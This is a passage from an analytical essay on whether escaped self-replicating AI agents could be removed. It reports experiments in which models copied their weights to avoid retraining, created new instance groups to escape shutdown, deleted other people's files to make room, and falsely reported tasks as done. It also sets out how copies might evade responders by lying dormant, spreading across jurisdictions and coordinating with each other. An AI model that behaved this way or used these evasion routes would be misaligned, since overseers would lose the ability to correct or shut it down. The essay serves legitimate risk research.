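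The irreversibility claim therefore fits idle copies best. Once weights are public and enough people want them, no company, court or government has a practical way to erase every copy, short of searching private disks around the world. This claim is strong and well supported, but it is about whether a file exists, and the irreversible step is the release or leak. It applies to a model that people run for themselves only in the sense that others can always start it again. It hardly applies to an agent that depends on an operator's account, because there is an operator to find and a payment to stop. The warnings are about agents that maintain themselves. Evidence from leaked files can't show whether their spread would be irreversible, because that depends on how fast they would spread and how fast people could remove them.

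## Escaped pathogens and the arithmetic of removing every copy

Suppose responders search every computer they can reach for copies of an escaped model, and find and remove each copy with probability *d*, independently of the others. The chance of removing all *n* copies in one sweep is then *d*ⁿ. If *d* is 99 per cent, the chance of removing every copy is about 37 per cent when there are 100 copies, and about 0.004 per cent, or one in 23,000, when there are 1,000.

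Responders can search more than once, however, and if the copies don't multiply, repeating even a much poorer search soon clears them. With 1,000 copies and *d* at 0.9, the first sweep leaves about 100 copies, the second about 10 and the third about one. The chance that none is left is 37 per cent after three sweeps and 99 per cent after five.

Repeated sweeps don't help against copies that no search can detect. If ten of the 1,000 are on machines that responders cannot inspect, those ten remain after any number of sweeps. Sweeps also work less well when some copies are merely harder to find than others. Suppose each sweep finds 900 of the copies with probability 0.99 and the other 100 with probability 0.3. The first sweep removes 92 per cent of the total, but about 34 copies survive the third, nearly all of them from the harder group. If every sweep removed 92 per cent of the remaining copies,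 fewer than one would be left on average after three. Responders can therefore learn little from early success about how long it will take to remove the last copies.

### Copies that multiply

A self-maintaining agent would also make new copies between sweeps. Let λ be the rate at which each running copy produces new ones, and μ the rate at which each copy disappears, either because people remove it or it breaks down. If μ is 0.1 per day, a copy lasts ten days on average.

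Start with one copy, and let *q* be the chance that it and all its descendants eventually disappear. Either the copy disappears before it replicates, which has probability μ/(λ+μ), or it replicates first, which has probability λ/(λ+μ). If it disappears, the line has ended. If it replicates, there are two copies, and both of their lines must die out, which has probability *q*². Therefore

*q* = μ/(λ+μ) + [λ/(λ+μ)] × *q*²

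This equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = μ/λ, and the smaller one is the probability of extinction. If copies disappear at least as fast as they multiply, the population is certain to die out. Otherwise, one copy's line dies out with probability μ/λ. A population of *n* copies dies out only if all *n* lines do, and the probability of that is (μ/λ)ⁿ.

| Removal rate divided by copying rate | Chance of dying out from 1 copy | From 10 copies | From 100 copies |
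|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | practically nil |
| 0.8 | 80% | 11% | practically nil |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 or more | certain | certain | certain |

Luck can therefore end an outbreak only while it is small, unless removal almost keeps pace with copying. Once there are hundreds of copies, the result depends almost entirely on whether responders can raise the removal rate, μ, to the copying rate, λ. If they can, even a million copies will eventually disappear, because each copy will make, on average, no more than one other before it is removed.

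How soon copies must disappear depends on how fast they multiply. If a population would double every ten days without interference (an illustrative figure), each copy takes about 14 days on average to make another. The population doubles sooner than that because the new copies start copying too. The average copy must therefore disappear within about 14 days. If the population doubled every day, the limit would be about 35 hours.

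Meeting the limit exactly would still leave a very long wait. With ten-day doubling, 1,000 copies take about seven and a half months to dwindle to one if the average copy lasts ten days, and about three months if it lasts seven. The copies can do harm throughout that time, so even a recall that is certain to succeed may finish too late to prevent the damage.

### Where the calculation breaks down

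Real copies would not be independent. If they all entered through the same security flaw or all rely on the same payment service, one measure can reach every copy. Suppose a measure has a 99 per cent chance of working, and works on either all the copies or none. It then has a 99 per cent chance of removing all 1,000 copies. If it had a separate 99 per cent chance of removing each copy, the chance of removing all 1,000 would be about 0.004 per cent. But similarity can also protect the copies. If searchers cannot recognise one method of hiding, they will miss every copy that uses it each time they search.

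To keep removing the same fraction of copies each day, the response must also grow with the outbreak. If the number of copies would otherwise double every ten days, a team that can clean at most 50 machines a day keeps up only while there are fewer than about 720 copies. Above that number, the team falls further behind every day. Automatic removal would raise the limit a great deal.

The copying rate cannot stay constant either, because the copies will run short of suitable machines. If a cleaned machine remains as vulnerable as before, the population levels off where removals balance new copies. When μ is 0.8 of λ, it levels off with copies on a fifth of the suitable machines. In theory, a long enough run of chance removals would eventually eliminate any such population, but with many machines this could take too long to matter. If owners instead repair the flaw as they clean, the supply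 of vulnerable machines shrinks and the outbreak can end by itself.

An idle copy can restart an outbreak that has died out. Suppose somebody starts one new copy a month from a stored file. Running copies would double every ten days if nobody removed them, but responders remove each one after ten days. Every restarted line dies out, yet on average about one copy is running at any time. Responders have suppressed the population almost completely, but they must keep removing copies for as long as the restarts continue.

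### Outbreaks that people contained

Viruses that escape from laboratories are a rough test of these calculations, since they also copy themselves and spread among hosts that no single party controls. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, count 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. The list probably omits leaks that infected nobody or went unnoticed, so these figures do not show how likely an escape is to spread.

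SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, escaped from laboratories six times in 2003 and 2004. In Singapore, a graduate student working on a different virus caught it from contaminated samples and exposed 84 people, none of whom fell ill. In Taiwan, a scientist caught it after hurriedly cleaning up a leaking waste bag, then flew to a conference. Health officials quarantined 74 to 95 of his contacts, depending on the report.

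The virus that escaped in Beijing spread further. A student at the national virology institute, who did not work with SARS, infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. By the end of April 2004 officials had quarantined 747 people, although investigators eventually counted only 11 cases, including two students infected separately in February. Dhawan and colleagues think quarantine and isolation may explain why the outbreak stayed small, and note that the season was also unfavourable to the virus.

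Officials in Beijing isolated people who might be infected without first establishing who was, which avoids the arithmetic of *d*ⁿ. A responder who cannot tell which machines hold copies could likewise disconnect every machine that might. British authorities did something similar in 2007, when foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious livestock infection, escaped from a research and vaccine site at Pirbright. The virus infected 278 animals on eight premises, and the authorities had 1,578 animals killed. Losses were estimated at £200 million.

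The British outbreak also shows the danger of stopping too soon. After infections on two farms, officials judged the outbreak over, lifted the limits on moving livestock and relaxed their surveillance, but they had missed an infected farm. The disease reappeared in mid-September and reached six more farms. Gruetzemacher also warns against lifting emergency measures too early.

These outbreaks were small when responders found them, and the possible carriers were mostly identifiable. Every SARS infection also ends without intervention, because the patient either recovers or dies. The two students infected in February recovered without passing the virus on, months before the official investigation identified them. A running copy of an AI agent has no comparable natural end, although it may run out of money or lose its machine.

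### The influenza strain that came back

H1N1, a type of influenza that had circulated in people since 1918, disappeared in 1957 when a new type, H2N2, displaced it. It returned twenty years later. *The Re-Emergence of H1N1 Influenza Virus in 1977* explains why virologists found this suspicious. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, but the 1977 virus was very similar to one from 1950. The usual explanation is that some laboratory, still unidentified, had kept it frozen.

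How the virus got out is less certain. Dhawan and colleagues treat the outbreak as an accidental release, while *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015) calls it only "probably not a natural event". *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* also considers an escape from a live vaccine trial. In each of these accounts, a stored sample restarted the spread of a virus that had been absent from humans for a generation.

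The return of H1N1 in 1977 is the best historical support for the worry that idle copies can act as a reserve. It also weakens the reply that a restarted agent would face the same obstacles as before. H1N1 faced fewer obstacles in 1977 than in 1957 because people under about 20 had never been exposed to it and had no immunity. An agent restarted from stored weights could also face fewer obstacles. After ten years of inactivity, owners will have replaced the computers they once repaired, the new ones will have other flaws, and the people who ran the first recall may have moved on.

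The virus also had at least four months to spread before anyone could have organised a response. It was spreading in northeast China by May 1977, but the Soviet Union did not report its own outbreak to the World Health Organization until September, according to Dhawan and colleagues, or December, according to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*.

The H1N1 influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 circulated for 32 years. *Antigenic and structural analysis of the influenza hemagglutinin lateral patch* attributes its extinction in 2009 to the arrival of a new pandemic strain. A competing strain had also displaced H1N1 in 1957. AI agents that compete for the same machines might displace each other too, but people would then face whichever agent spread best. Health services try to limit the harm of seasonal influenza, not eradicate it, so the strain's long survival is not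 evidence of how a determined eradication campaign would have fared.

H2N2, the type that displaced H1N1 in 1957, also later stopped circulating in people, and its human strains now exist only in stored samples. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* recounts that in 2005 somebody accidentally included it in test kits sent to laboratories in 18 countries. American and international health agencies told the laboratories to destroy the samples. The agencies could at least attempt this recall because the kits had gone to professional laboratories, which had little reason to keep a dangerous virus they hadn't asked for. A leaked model is harder to recall because the thousands of people who download it chose to have it, and nobody has a list of them.

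### A virus that outran its containment plan

The escape most like the feared AI outbreak happened in Australia in 1995. Scientists there wanted to control wild rabbits with rabbit calicivirus, which kills most infected adults within days. They tested it in a quarantine compound on Wardang Island, about four kilometres off the coast.

*Rabbit haemorrhagic disease* (Schwensow, Cooke and colleagues, 2014) reconstructs what followed. The virus began to spread between the rabbit pens on 23 September and infected a rabbit outside the quarantine area the next day. It reached the mainland around 1 October, but nobody found a dead rabbit there that tested positive until 12 October. By 22 October it had appeared about 250 kilometres from the island. Across the region it advanced by 2 to 9 kilometres a day, far faster than rabbits could have carried it.

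The emergency response worked on the island. According to Meat & Livestock Australia's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996), the team killed most of the rabbits by poisoning, fumigation and ripping up their burrows, and recorded the last active case there on 19 October. But flies had probably already carried the virus across the water. Researchers caught blowflies carrying it just outside the quarantine area on 24 September, five days before they found the first infected rabbit there.

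Australia had prepared a plan, Operation Garter, in case the virus escaped to the mainland. The plan failed, according to *Australia's War against Rabbits*, Effler's (2015) review of a book by one of the scientists involved. *Comparative Epidemiology of Rabbit Haemorrhagic Disease Virus Strains from Viral Sequence Data* reports that the virus was established nationwide within 12 months. Responders pushed the removal rate well above the copying rate on the island, but the removal rate was close to zero in places where nobody was looking yet.

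The virus survived afterwards by spreading between rabbit populations. At Turretfield, a research site near Adelaide, outbreaks lasted only a few weeks each spring. Schwensow and colleagues compared the genes of viruses from 58 dead rabbits collected there between 1999 and 2011, and found that one year's virus rarely descended from the previous year's. The virus apparently died out at Turretfield and then returned from another population. Similarly, clearing AI agents from one company's network would remove them only briefly if the network stayed vulnerable and other networks still had copies.

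What people wanted also changed. The virus had been due for release in 1998. A speaker in *Rabbit calicivirus* (1999), an account by CSIRO, the national science agency that ran the tests, says a bigger debate about releasing it "was just left behind". Ministers approved its deliberate release in September 1996. O'Brien and Thomas (1998), in *Rabbit calicivirus*, report that 78 per cent of 472 public submissions supported this and that more than 700 releases followed. New Zealand's government decided in July 1997 not to import the virus, but the virus turned up there the next month. Farmers reportedly put infected rabbits through kitchen blenders and spread the result on carrot bait.

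O'Brien and Thomas, who worked for the Australian government, called self-replicating agents "unmanageable" and their release "irreversible", but they did not mean this as a reason to reject the virus. Self-replication also made it cheap, since one release could go on killing rabbits for years. Their judgement is well founded for a virus in wild animals. But the case is strong evidence about recalls only for the first few weeks, when people tried to stop the virus and failed. After that, most of those who could have led a recall wanted the virus to stay. People might likewise want to keep AI agents that ran on their machines and earned them money.

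### What made smallpox eradicable

Smallpox was far more widespread than the laboratory outbreaks of SARS and foot-and-mouth disease, and people still got rid of it. The World Health Assembly, where the World Health Organization's member states vote, first resolved to eradicate it in 1959, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. So even a widespread, long-established pathogen can sometimes be removed. But the Assembly had passed a similar resolution on malaria in 1955, as *Challenges to global measles eradication* notes, and malaria is still here. Henderson (1998), in *Eradication*, attributes part of the smallpox programme's success to lessons from that costly failure.

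Few pathogens have been eradicated. *Possible Paths to Measles Eradication* lists only smallpox, the cattle disease rinderpest and two of the three wild types of poliovirus. In *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, Dowdle recalls that an international task force reviewed more than 80 infectious diseases in 1993 and judged six of them eradicable. His paper also reports that a 1997 workshop settled on three main indicators of whether eradication is feasible.

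One requirement for eradicating a pathogen is an effective intervention that interrupts transmission, such as the smallpox vaccine, which gave lifelong protection. Against AI copies, switching off or wiping a machine always stops the copy on it, and patching a security flaw keeps out any agent that depends on that flaw. An agent that can find other flaws could still get in, so a patch is a weaker barrier against a capable agent than the vaccine was against smallpox.

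Another condition is a practical test that detects any infection capable of spreading. *Use of ‘eradication’ in HIV cure-related research* notes that smallpox patients were easy to identify because their symptoms were obvious. An AI copy that uses a large share of a machine's computing power can also be noticed, but only if somebody checks. Dowdle adds that the test must be simple enough to use in laboratories worldwide, despite their very different resources. A method that detects copies in a large cloud company but not on a neglected household device would not meet that requirement.

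The remaining indicator is that the agent needs humans for its life cycle, with no other animal host and no ability to multiply in the environment. Smallpox met this condition too. The nearest equivalent for AI is a model whose copies exist only where responders can reach them. Any open-weight model fails this test, though a stolen model that has not become public might pass. Dowdle says that a separate reservoir does not rule out eradication if people can target it effectively, but nobody has a way to target files on private disks.

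Dowdle calls a disease eradicated when infections have fallen permanently to zero worldwide and nobody needs to take further measures. An infectious agent is extinct only when it no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory, and he lists "none" as the example of extinction. So smallpox counts as eradicated although the virus still exists in storage. By that standard, people could eradicate a population of AI agents while the weights remained on disks, provided that nobody restarted them. That condition is realistic for smallpox because few people could obtain the virus. If the weights were public, thousands of people could start a copy at any time, so responders would have to keep watching for new copies. Dowdle would call that control, the level at which health services manage most infectious diseases.

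Besides meeting the technical criteria, Dowdle says, an eradication campaign needs a strategy tested in a limited area and political commitment from beginning to end. He warns that war can interrupt a campaign and that some countries may not follow the plan. Keeping many governments committed is a separate problem from finding every copy of an AI. Dowdle also stresses that a disease that looks impossible to eradicate today may not look so later, because researchers may develop better tools or find that a feared obstacle does not matter in practice. The same caution applies to declaring an outbreak of AI agents irreversible based on current methods.

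### How copies of a model differ from viruses

Several differences favour the people trying to remove AI copies. A virus can multiply in almost any susceptible body, while a capable model needs a machine with a large amount of fast memory, and there are far fewer such machines than rabbits in Australia. The smallpox campaign had to deliver vaccine person by person and took 18 years from the first resolution to the last natural case. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers within days, although owners don't always install it. Responders can also disconnect a computer, copy its disk and study the agent at leisure, and they can destroy the machine without the ethical objections to killing a patient.

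These advantages matter more on machines that someone maintains. Rabbit farmers in Europe and Asia had effective vaccines against calicivirus by the late 1980s, but the vaccines did little for wild rabbits, which have no owner to vaccinate them. A company's servers resemble the farmed rabbits because they have administrators. The poorly secured television boxes that Anthropic studied are closer to the wild rabbits, since many of their owners will never install a fix. Such devices are also too weak to run large models, which limits how capable the copies on them can be.

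Other differences favour the copies. The rabbit virus took weeks to spread a few hundred kilometres, but Palisade's agents moved between continents, so distance gives responders no time to prepare. Most rabbits that catch calicivirus die within days, so the virus must keep reaching new ones. A copy need not damage its machine and can stay there for as long as the owner tolerates it or fails to notice. Waiting therefore does not reliably reduce the number of copies.

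The most important difference between a virus and a capable AI agent is that the agent can plan. A virus changes only through random mutation and selection, though this can happen quickly. Australian researchers detected changes in myxoma, an earlier rabbit virus, within two years of its release. But a virus cannot predict what responders will do next. A capable agent could read the published patch, look for machines without it and tell other copies which methods had failed. It might stay inactive during a search, or put copies in countries that do not cooperate with each other. The copies would then be learning from the search, so we could no longer assume that each sweep has the same chance of finding a copy as the one before.

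This advantage has limits, because copies that share lessons have to communicate, and investigators who capture one copy may be able to read its messages and trace the others. Responders also share lessons, and could use their own AI systems on much better hardware. An agent that hides by staying inactive also loses time it could spend making copies. Hiding helps it only if that slows removal by a larger factor than it slows copying.

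## What experiments show about AI systems spreading unaided

The main experiments have measured some of the factors that determine how fast AI copies make new copies, usually under conditions that favour the copies. They provide much less evidence about how fast people could remove the copies.

### Copying onto a machine that the researchers supplied

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports tests by Fudan University researchers on 32 open-weight models released between May 2024 and January 2025. The researchers gave each model a general-purpose harness and told it to set itself up as a new running instance on a second machine. The instruction included the address of a service that would provide the machine, and the login details for it. The model had to request the machine, transfer its weights and harness, work out which software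 was missing and start everything. A trial succeeded if the copy answered a greeting within two hours for the larger models or 40 minutes for the rest.

Eleven of the 32 models replicated themselves at least once in ten trials, and the best did so in seven. One of the eleven had only about 14 billion weights, few enough to run on a personal computer. The paper gives this model's success rate as 10 per cent in one place and 30 per cent in another. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to replicate more often.

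The result supports part of premise 2, that a surviving copy can restart the spread. It shows that some models from 2024 could already copy themselves if they had a harness and access to a suitable machine. It has no bearing on premise 1, which concerns independent compute, because both "machines" were containers (sealed-off environments that behave like separate computers) on the same physical server. Unplugging that server would have stopped both the parent and the copy.

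OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on replication tasks and reported that the models could complete only a few of the steps. Pan and colleagues think those tests underestimated the models because of the harnesses, which the companies had not fully described. Their Fudan harness made the model write down what it still lacked and plan three steps ahead. This may not explain the whole difference, but a model that fails with one harness may succeed with another, so a failed test is weak evidence that a model is incapable.

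The team also made the second machine harder to use, for example by leaving too little disk space. The model sometimes deleted existing files or stopped other programs to make room for itself. This helped it finish, but if somebody had relied on the machine, the damage would also have given the owner a reason to investigate.

### Testing the skills separately

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the component skills one at a time. Its 2025 benchmark, *RepliBench*, has 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining the weights, installing them on new machines, getting money or computing power, and keeping hold of the machines. AISI tested seven leading models. For 15 of the 20 groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this was true of only nine groups.

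The models were good at renting servers through simulated cloud websites and at handling cryptocurrency. All of them failed an identity check that required a selfie and a matching photograph of an identity document. They also struggled to set up agents that kept running reliably and to get weights past realistic security measures. AISI expected models to do much better on the identity check because companies had released better image generators since the test. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still found identity checks to be an obstacle. It judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to tell how today's abilities would develop.

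AISI designed the benchmark mainly to show when a model cannot replicate. A model that fails the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that passes them all may still fail to combine them. If replication took ten steps and a model had a 90 per cent chance of completing each, it would complete all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. Failing a task also does not always mean that a model is unable to do it. Some models reported finishing a task when they had done nothing, and others identified the environment as a simulation and then refused to continue.

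RepliBench is relevant to premise 1 because an agent that cannot rent computers in its own right has fewer ways to reach independent compute. Its persistence tasks are also relevant to premise 4, which says that copies last or multiply despite removals, although those tasks involved no removals. AISI built the benchmark out of concern that the risks from replication "may be especially difficult to reverse", which is weaker than calling them irreversible. None of its tasks tested how difficult the risks are to reverse.

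Uuk and colleagues based their "speculative" rating on the Fudan study and RepliBench. The two results are compatible, though they appear to conflict, because a model could copy itself onto a machine it has been given and still be unable to pass an identity check to obtain one. The reviewers themselves call the studies complementary and say that more generous scoring would raise their rating to "weakly plausible". They did not include the 2026 experiments in the rating.

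### Breaking in and copying in one task

Palisade's study, published in May 2026, made the agent gain access to the machine as well as copy a model onto it. Air and colleagues told each agent to break into a named computer, which they had deliberately made vulnerable, and to install a working model and harness there. The Claude and GPT models copied an open-weight Qwen model instead of themselves. A run counted as a success if the installed model answered. These are the results for the first target:

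| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
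| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 nine months later. Excluding refusals, the success rate rose from 6 per cent for Opus 4 to 81 per cent for Opus 4.6. Chance cannot plausibly explain this rise, since each model had 36 non-refusing runs and the 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 2 to 18 per cent and 65 to 90 per cent. Counting every run, Opus 4.6 succeeded 72 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 succeeded only 15 per cent of the time because it refused more than half its runs.

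Opus 4 gained full control of the target machine in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only eight. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of 37 runs, though only six of its copies answered. Opus 4.6 transferred them in 35 of 36. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from moving and installing a large model, which is ordinary technical work. This improvement is more likely to carry over to real conditions because installing a model takes much the same work on any suitable machine, while the researchers had made the break-in artificially easy.

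Each target had a single simple flaw and none of the protective layers that real deployments would have, such as intrusion detection. The researchers had also left login details where an agent that exploited the flaw could find them, and they told the agent which machine to attack. Outside the laboratory, the agent would first have to find a machine with enough graphics memory that it could break into. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it. The 81 per cent success rate therefore applies to an agent that has already found a suitable and badly protected machine.

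### From one copy to a chain

To find out whether copies could make further copies, the researchers started new runs from copies that earlier agents had installed. Among runs in which the larger Qwen model did not refuse, it succeeded in 19 per cent at the first stage, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. Each stage had a different target, so the decline does not show that copies get worse with each generation. If each chain had only one attempt per stage, about one in 900 would get through all three.

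A real agent could try again after a failure. At the third-stage success rate, it would need about 16 attempts on average to make one working copy. The population would then grow only if each copy could reach at least 16 suitable machines before someone removed it. Air and colleagues measured the success rate, but not the supply of machines or the time until removal.

The chain across four countries, which used the 27-billion-weight Qwen model, took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave the first agent one prompt and did not intervene again. Each new copy attacked the next machine through a different flaw. The chain directly supports premise 2, because only the newest copy had to work for it to continue. The four machines belonged to three hosting companies, so the agent crossed from one company's computers to another's without technical difficulty. But premise 1 also requires separate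 control, which this chain lacked.

The demonstration was a single run, so it gives no success rate. The researchers also set up each machine to direct its agent to one particular target, so each copy made at most one more. For an outbreak to grow, copies would have to find their own targets and keep finding them after the easiest ones were gone.

Each replication in the study took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, and conclude that agents could multiply faster than people could respond by hand. If every copy made another each hour, responders would have to remove the average copy within an hour just to stop the population from growing. But the 30 to 60 minutes do not include a search for targets, and the ten-day figure covers intrusions in general. The large file transfers might give agents away sooner.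 However, the researchers warn that such transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI, and that their agents did not all copy the files in the same way. Nobody was looking for the agents during the experiment, so it cannot show how quickly a security team would have caught them.

### Being able to replicate and being inclined to

All these success rates measure capability, which is what a model can do when asked. The evidence on propensity, which is whether a model would replicate without being asked, is weaker and depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. According to Air and colleagues, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations by the end of 2025, even though measured capability had risen from 5 to 60 per cent in two years.

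Models have tried to copy themselves in tests that gave them a reason to. In a 2024 experiment cited by Air and colleagues, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. Uuk and colleagues point out that role-playing or following instructions could explain such behaviour. A successful attempt could still have consequences, even if the model had no lasting wish to survive.

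The Fudan researchers report a case of replication "without explicit instructions", but the task they set more or less required it. They gave a model a notice saying that its system would be shut down for an upgrade, and told it to keep the system operating and preserve its running processes. The model then copied the old version to another server.

A model's propensity to copy itself affects how likely an outbreak is to start. It matters less to whether people could recall one, because a person can supply the instruction and each copy can pass it on, as in Palisade's chain. Refusals might interrupt the spread. The larger Qwen model refused in 62 per cent of runs at the first stage, none at the second and 78 per cent at the third, so a chain that depended on it could easily break. But a person who wanted to start an outbreak would have a strong reason to train the model not to refuse before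 releasing it.

### Copies that somebody tries to shut down

Of these studies, an experiment at the Shanghai AI Laboratory came closest to testing survival. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, put an agent in charge of an online service that ran on a cluster, a set of computers managed together. The service consisted of several identical instances of the agent, and an automated process kept shutting some of them down to free up resources. The agent could start more instances in the same group, which the process would shrink again, or create a separate group that the process did not touch. The researchers counted only creating a separate group as success.

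The tests covered 21 model variants, all released by mid-2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a separate group in 70 per cent of trials, DeepSeek-V3 in 50 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40 per cent. Fourteen of the variants never created one. Mistral Small, for example, started new instances in every trial but always put them in the group that the process was shrinking. In one trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded, but then checked the old group, found that the number of instances was still falling and created another group that it did not need.

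Liu and colleagues describe a move to a separate group as an "escape" from a threat to the agent's existence. But the agent's instructions made keeping the service continuously available its main mission and required it to act if the number of instances fell. A model following those instructions would try to replace lost instances whether or not it had a goal of surviving. The new group was also on the same cluster, where the administrator could have deleted it. The Claude agents must have copied only the surrounding software, since Anthropic kept the weights.

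Still, this experiment tested how agents respond to repeated shutdowns, which Palisade's did not. Some agents noticed that their first response was failing and changed their approach, an ability that would make active agents harder to remove than files or viruses. But the shutdown process they avoided followed a fixed rule and never looked for the new copies. A human responder who saw a second group appear would probably have shut it down too.

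Pan and colleagues also tested resistance to shutdown, in a single run with one model. They told the model to prevent its own program from being stopped, and it set up a background service to restart the program. When the researchers stopped the program by hand, the service restarted it. That would delay someone who knew only how to close the program, but the researchers could still have ended the run by switching off the container.

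In these four studies, no person or security program searched for the copies and tried to remove them all. Premise 3, that nobody can find and reach every copy, is therefore untested, as is the part of premise 4 about removal. The results don't show whether security teams could end an outbreak or how long that would take.

Copies might become harder to remove if they changed over time. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) points out that an agent that copies its weights file makes a perfect copy, so its descendants do not evolve by natural selection as viruses do. The paper instead studies models that write the code and training material for their offspring, starting with offspring that learn only to repeat the process. Most of its experiments use models with 10,000 to 1.2 million weights. These models are thousands of times smaller than the ones Palisade tested, so they are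 not evidence that a capable model could spread and evolve in this way. The agents in this section's other experiments could adapt only by changing what they did.

Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers can ever test the most dangerous abilities both realistically and responsibly. Nobody could justify releasing a replicating agent onto other people's computers to find out whether it survives. A safer test would use a closed network with ordinary security software and a mix of well-maintained and neglected machines, while a team tried to remove the copies. The researchers could count how many new copies each copy made before the team removed it. This test would leave out some of the hardest obstacles to a recall, such as owners who ignore a warning or governments that refuse to cooperate. The network's small size would also bias the results, because the agent would run out of new machines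 much sooner than on the internet.

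## What a copy needs to keep running

Sceptics of irreversibility point out that running copies need hardware. A limited number of computers can run a capable model, and their owners want them for other things. Copies must therefore rent or steal machines, and either way someone can notice and take the machines back. If the sceptics are right, this counts against premise 1, because a small number of owners would hold most of the suitable machines, and against premise 4, because the copies would soon run out of machines to move to. The strength of this argument depends mainly on the size of the model.

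### Memory and rent

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory. The memory they need equals the number of weights multiplied by the precision, which is the number of bits used to store each weight. A weight takes two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. Users often reduce the precision to fit a model onto a smaller machine, which lowers its quality somewhat. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so the total is more than the weights take up.

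In *Import AI 467*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that $250,000 a year would be 15 times the current spot price of an H100, a data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory. That implies a rent of about $1.90 an hour, or $46 a day. The following table applies this price to a model with 27 billion weights and to one whose file takes up 1 terabyte at 16 bits per weight.

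| Model | Precision | Size of weights | H100 cards needed | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights | 16 bits | 54 GB | 1 | $46 |
| 27 billion weights | 8 bits | 27 GB | 1 | $46 |
| 27 billion weights | 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 1, or a good gaming card | $46 or less |
| 1-terabyte file | 16 bits | 1,000 GB | 13 | $593 |
| 1-terabyte file | 8 bits | 500 GB | 7 | $319 |
| 1-terabyte file | 4 bits | 250 GB | 4 | $182 |

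Data-centre servers usually hold eight of these cards, so the terabyte model at full precision needs two servers, which cost about $730 a day, or $266,000 a year. Spot prices are also the cheapest, and they apply to spare capacity that the provider can take back at short notice, so an agent relying on them would often lose its machine.

There is no reliable public count of suitable machines, but a rough estimate is possible. Nvidia has sold millions of data-centre cards, most of which are in the data centres of cloud companies, AI developers and research institutions. A million H100s could hold at most 62,500 full-precision copies of the terabyte model, and only if they did no other work. They could hold a million copies of the smaller model, or two million at 8 bits. Gaming computers, workstations and older servers can also hold the smaller model, so it has millions of possible hosts.

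Some of those hosts are very cheap. Tom's Hardware's *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second* describes a hobbyist who ran a 27-billion-weight Qwen model at 8 bits on three retired data-centre cards. The model produced about 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Excluding memory, storage, a case and cooling, the parts cost $1,042, about the same as renting an H100 for 23 days.

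The finite-hosting argument is therefore strong for the terabyte model, because its copies would be expensive and most would have to run in professionally managed data centers. The argument is weaker for a 27-billion-weight model, which can be hosted almost anywhere. A model of that size was already able to copy itself in Palisade's experiments.

### A hundred gigabytes for every new host

O'Reilly's objection is to the transfer of the copy, not to running it once it arrives. He told The Guardian, in remarks that Futurism repeated, that sending 100 gigabytes to every new host would be "like walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". He also compared Palisade's test environments to soft jelly, and thought the results would look far less alarming in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

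On a fast office network that carries one gigabit a second, 100 gigabytes takes about 13 minutes to send. On a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second, it takes 11 hours. A 27-billion-weight model at 4 bits is 13.5 gigabytes, which would take less than two minutes on the office network and an hour and a half on the home connection. The objection is therefore much weaker for smaller models, although 13.5 gigabytes is still a lot of data for most malware to send.

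An agent can also have the new machine download the file from a public website, as some of Palisade's agents did. The download is just as large, but it comes from a well-known site and may look like an employee's choice. It would still stand out in an office where nobody works with AI models.

O'Reilly's point is persuasive for the companies he has in mind, which monitor their networks and own many of the machines that could run a large model. He says much less about a graphics card in a student's bedroom, where nobody is watching.

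### Whether an agent could buy its way in

An agent with money could try to buy or rent hardware instead of breaking into it. AI safety researchers disagree about whether anyone could prevent this. Those who think it could be prevented accept that it would be hard to stop an agent from making money through crime, but they think it would be fairly easy to stop it from spending the money on computing power. They also think that the more work a population of agents did, the easier it would be to detect.

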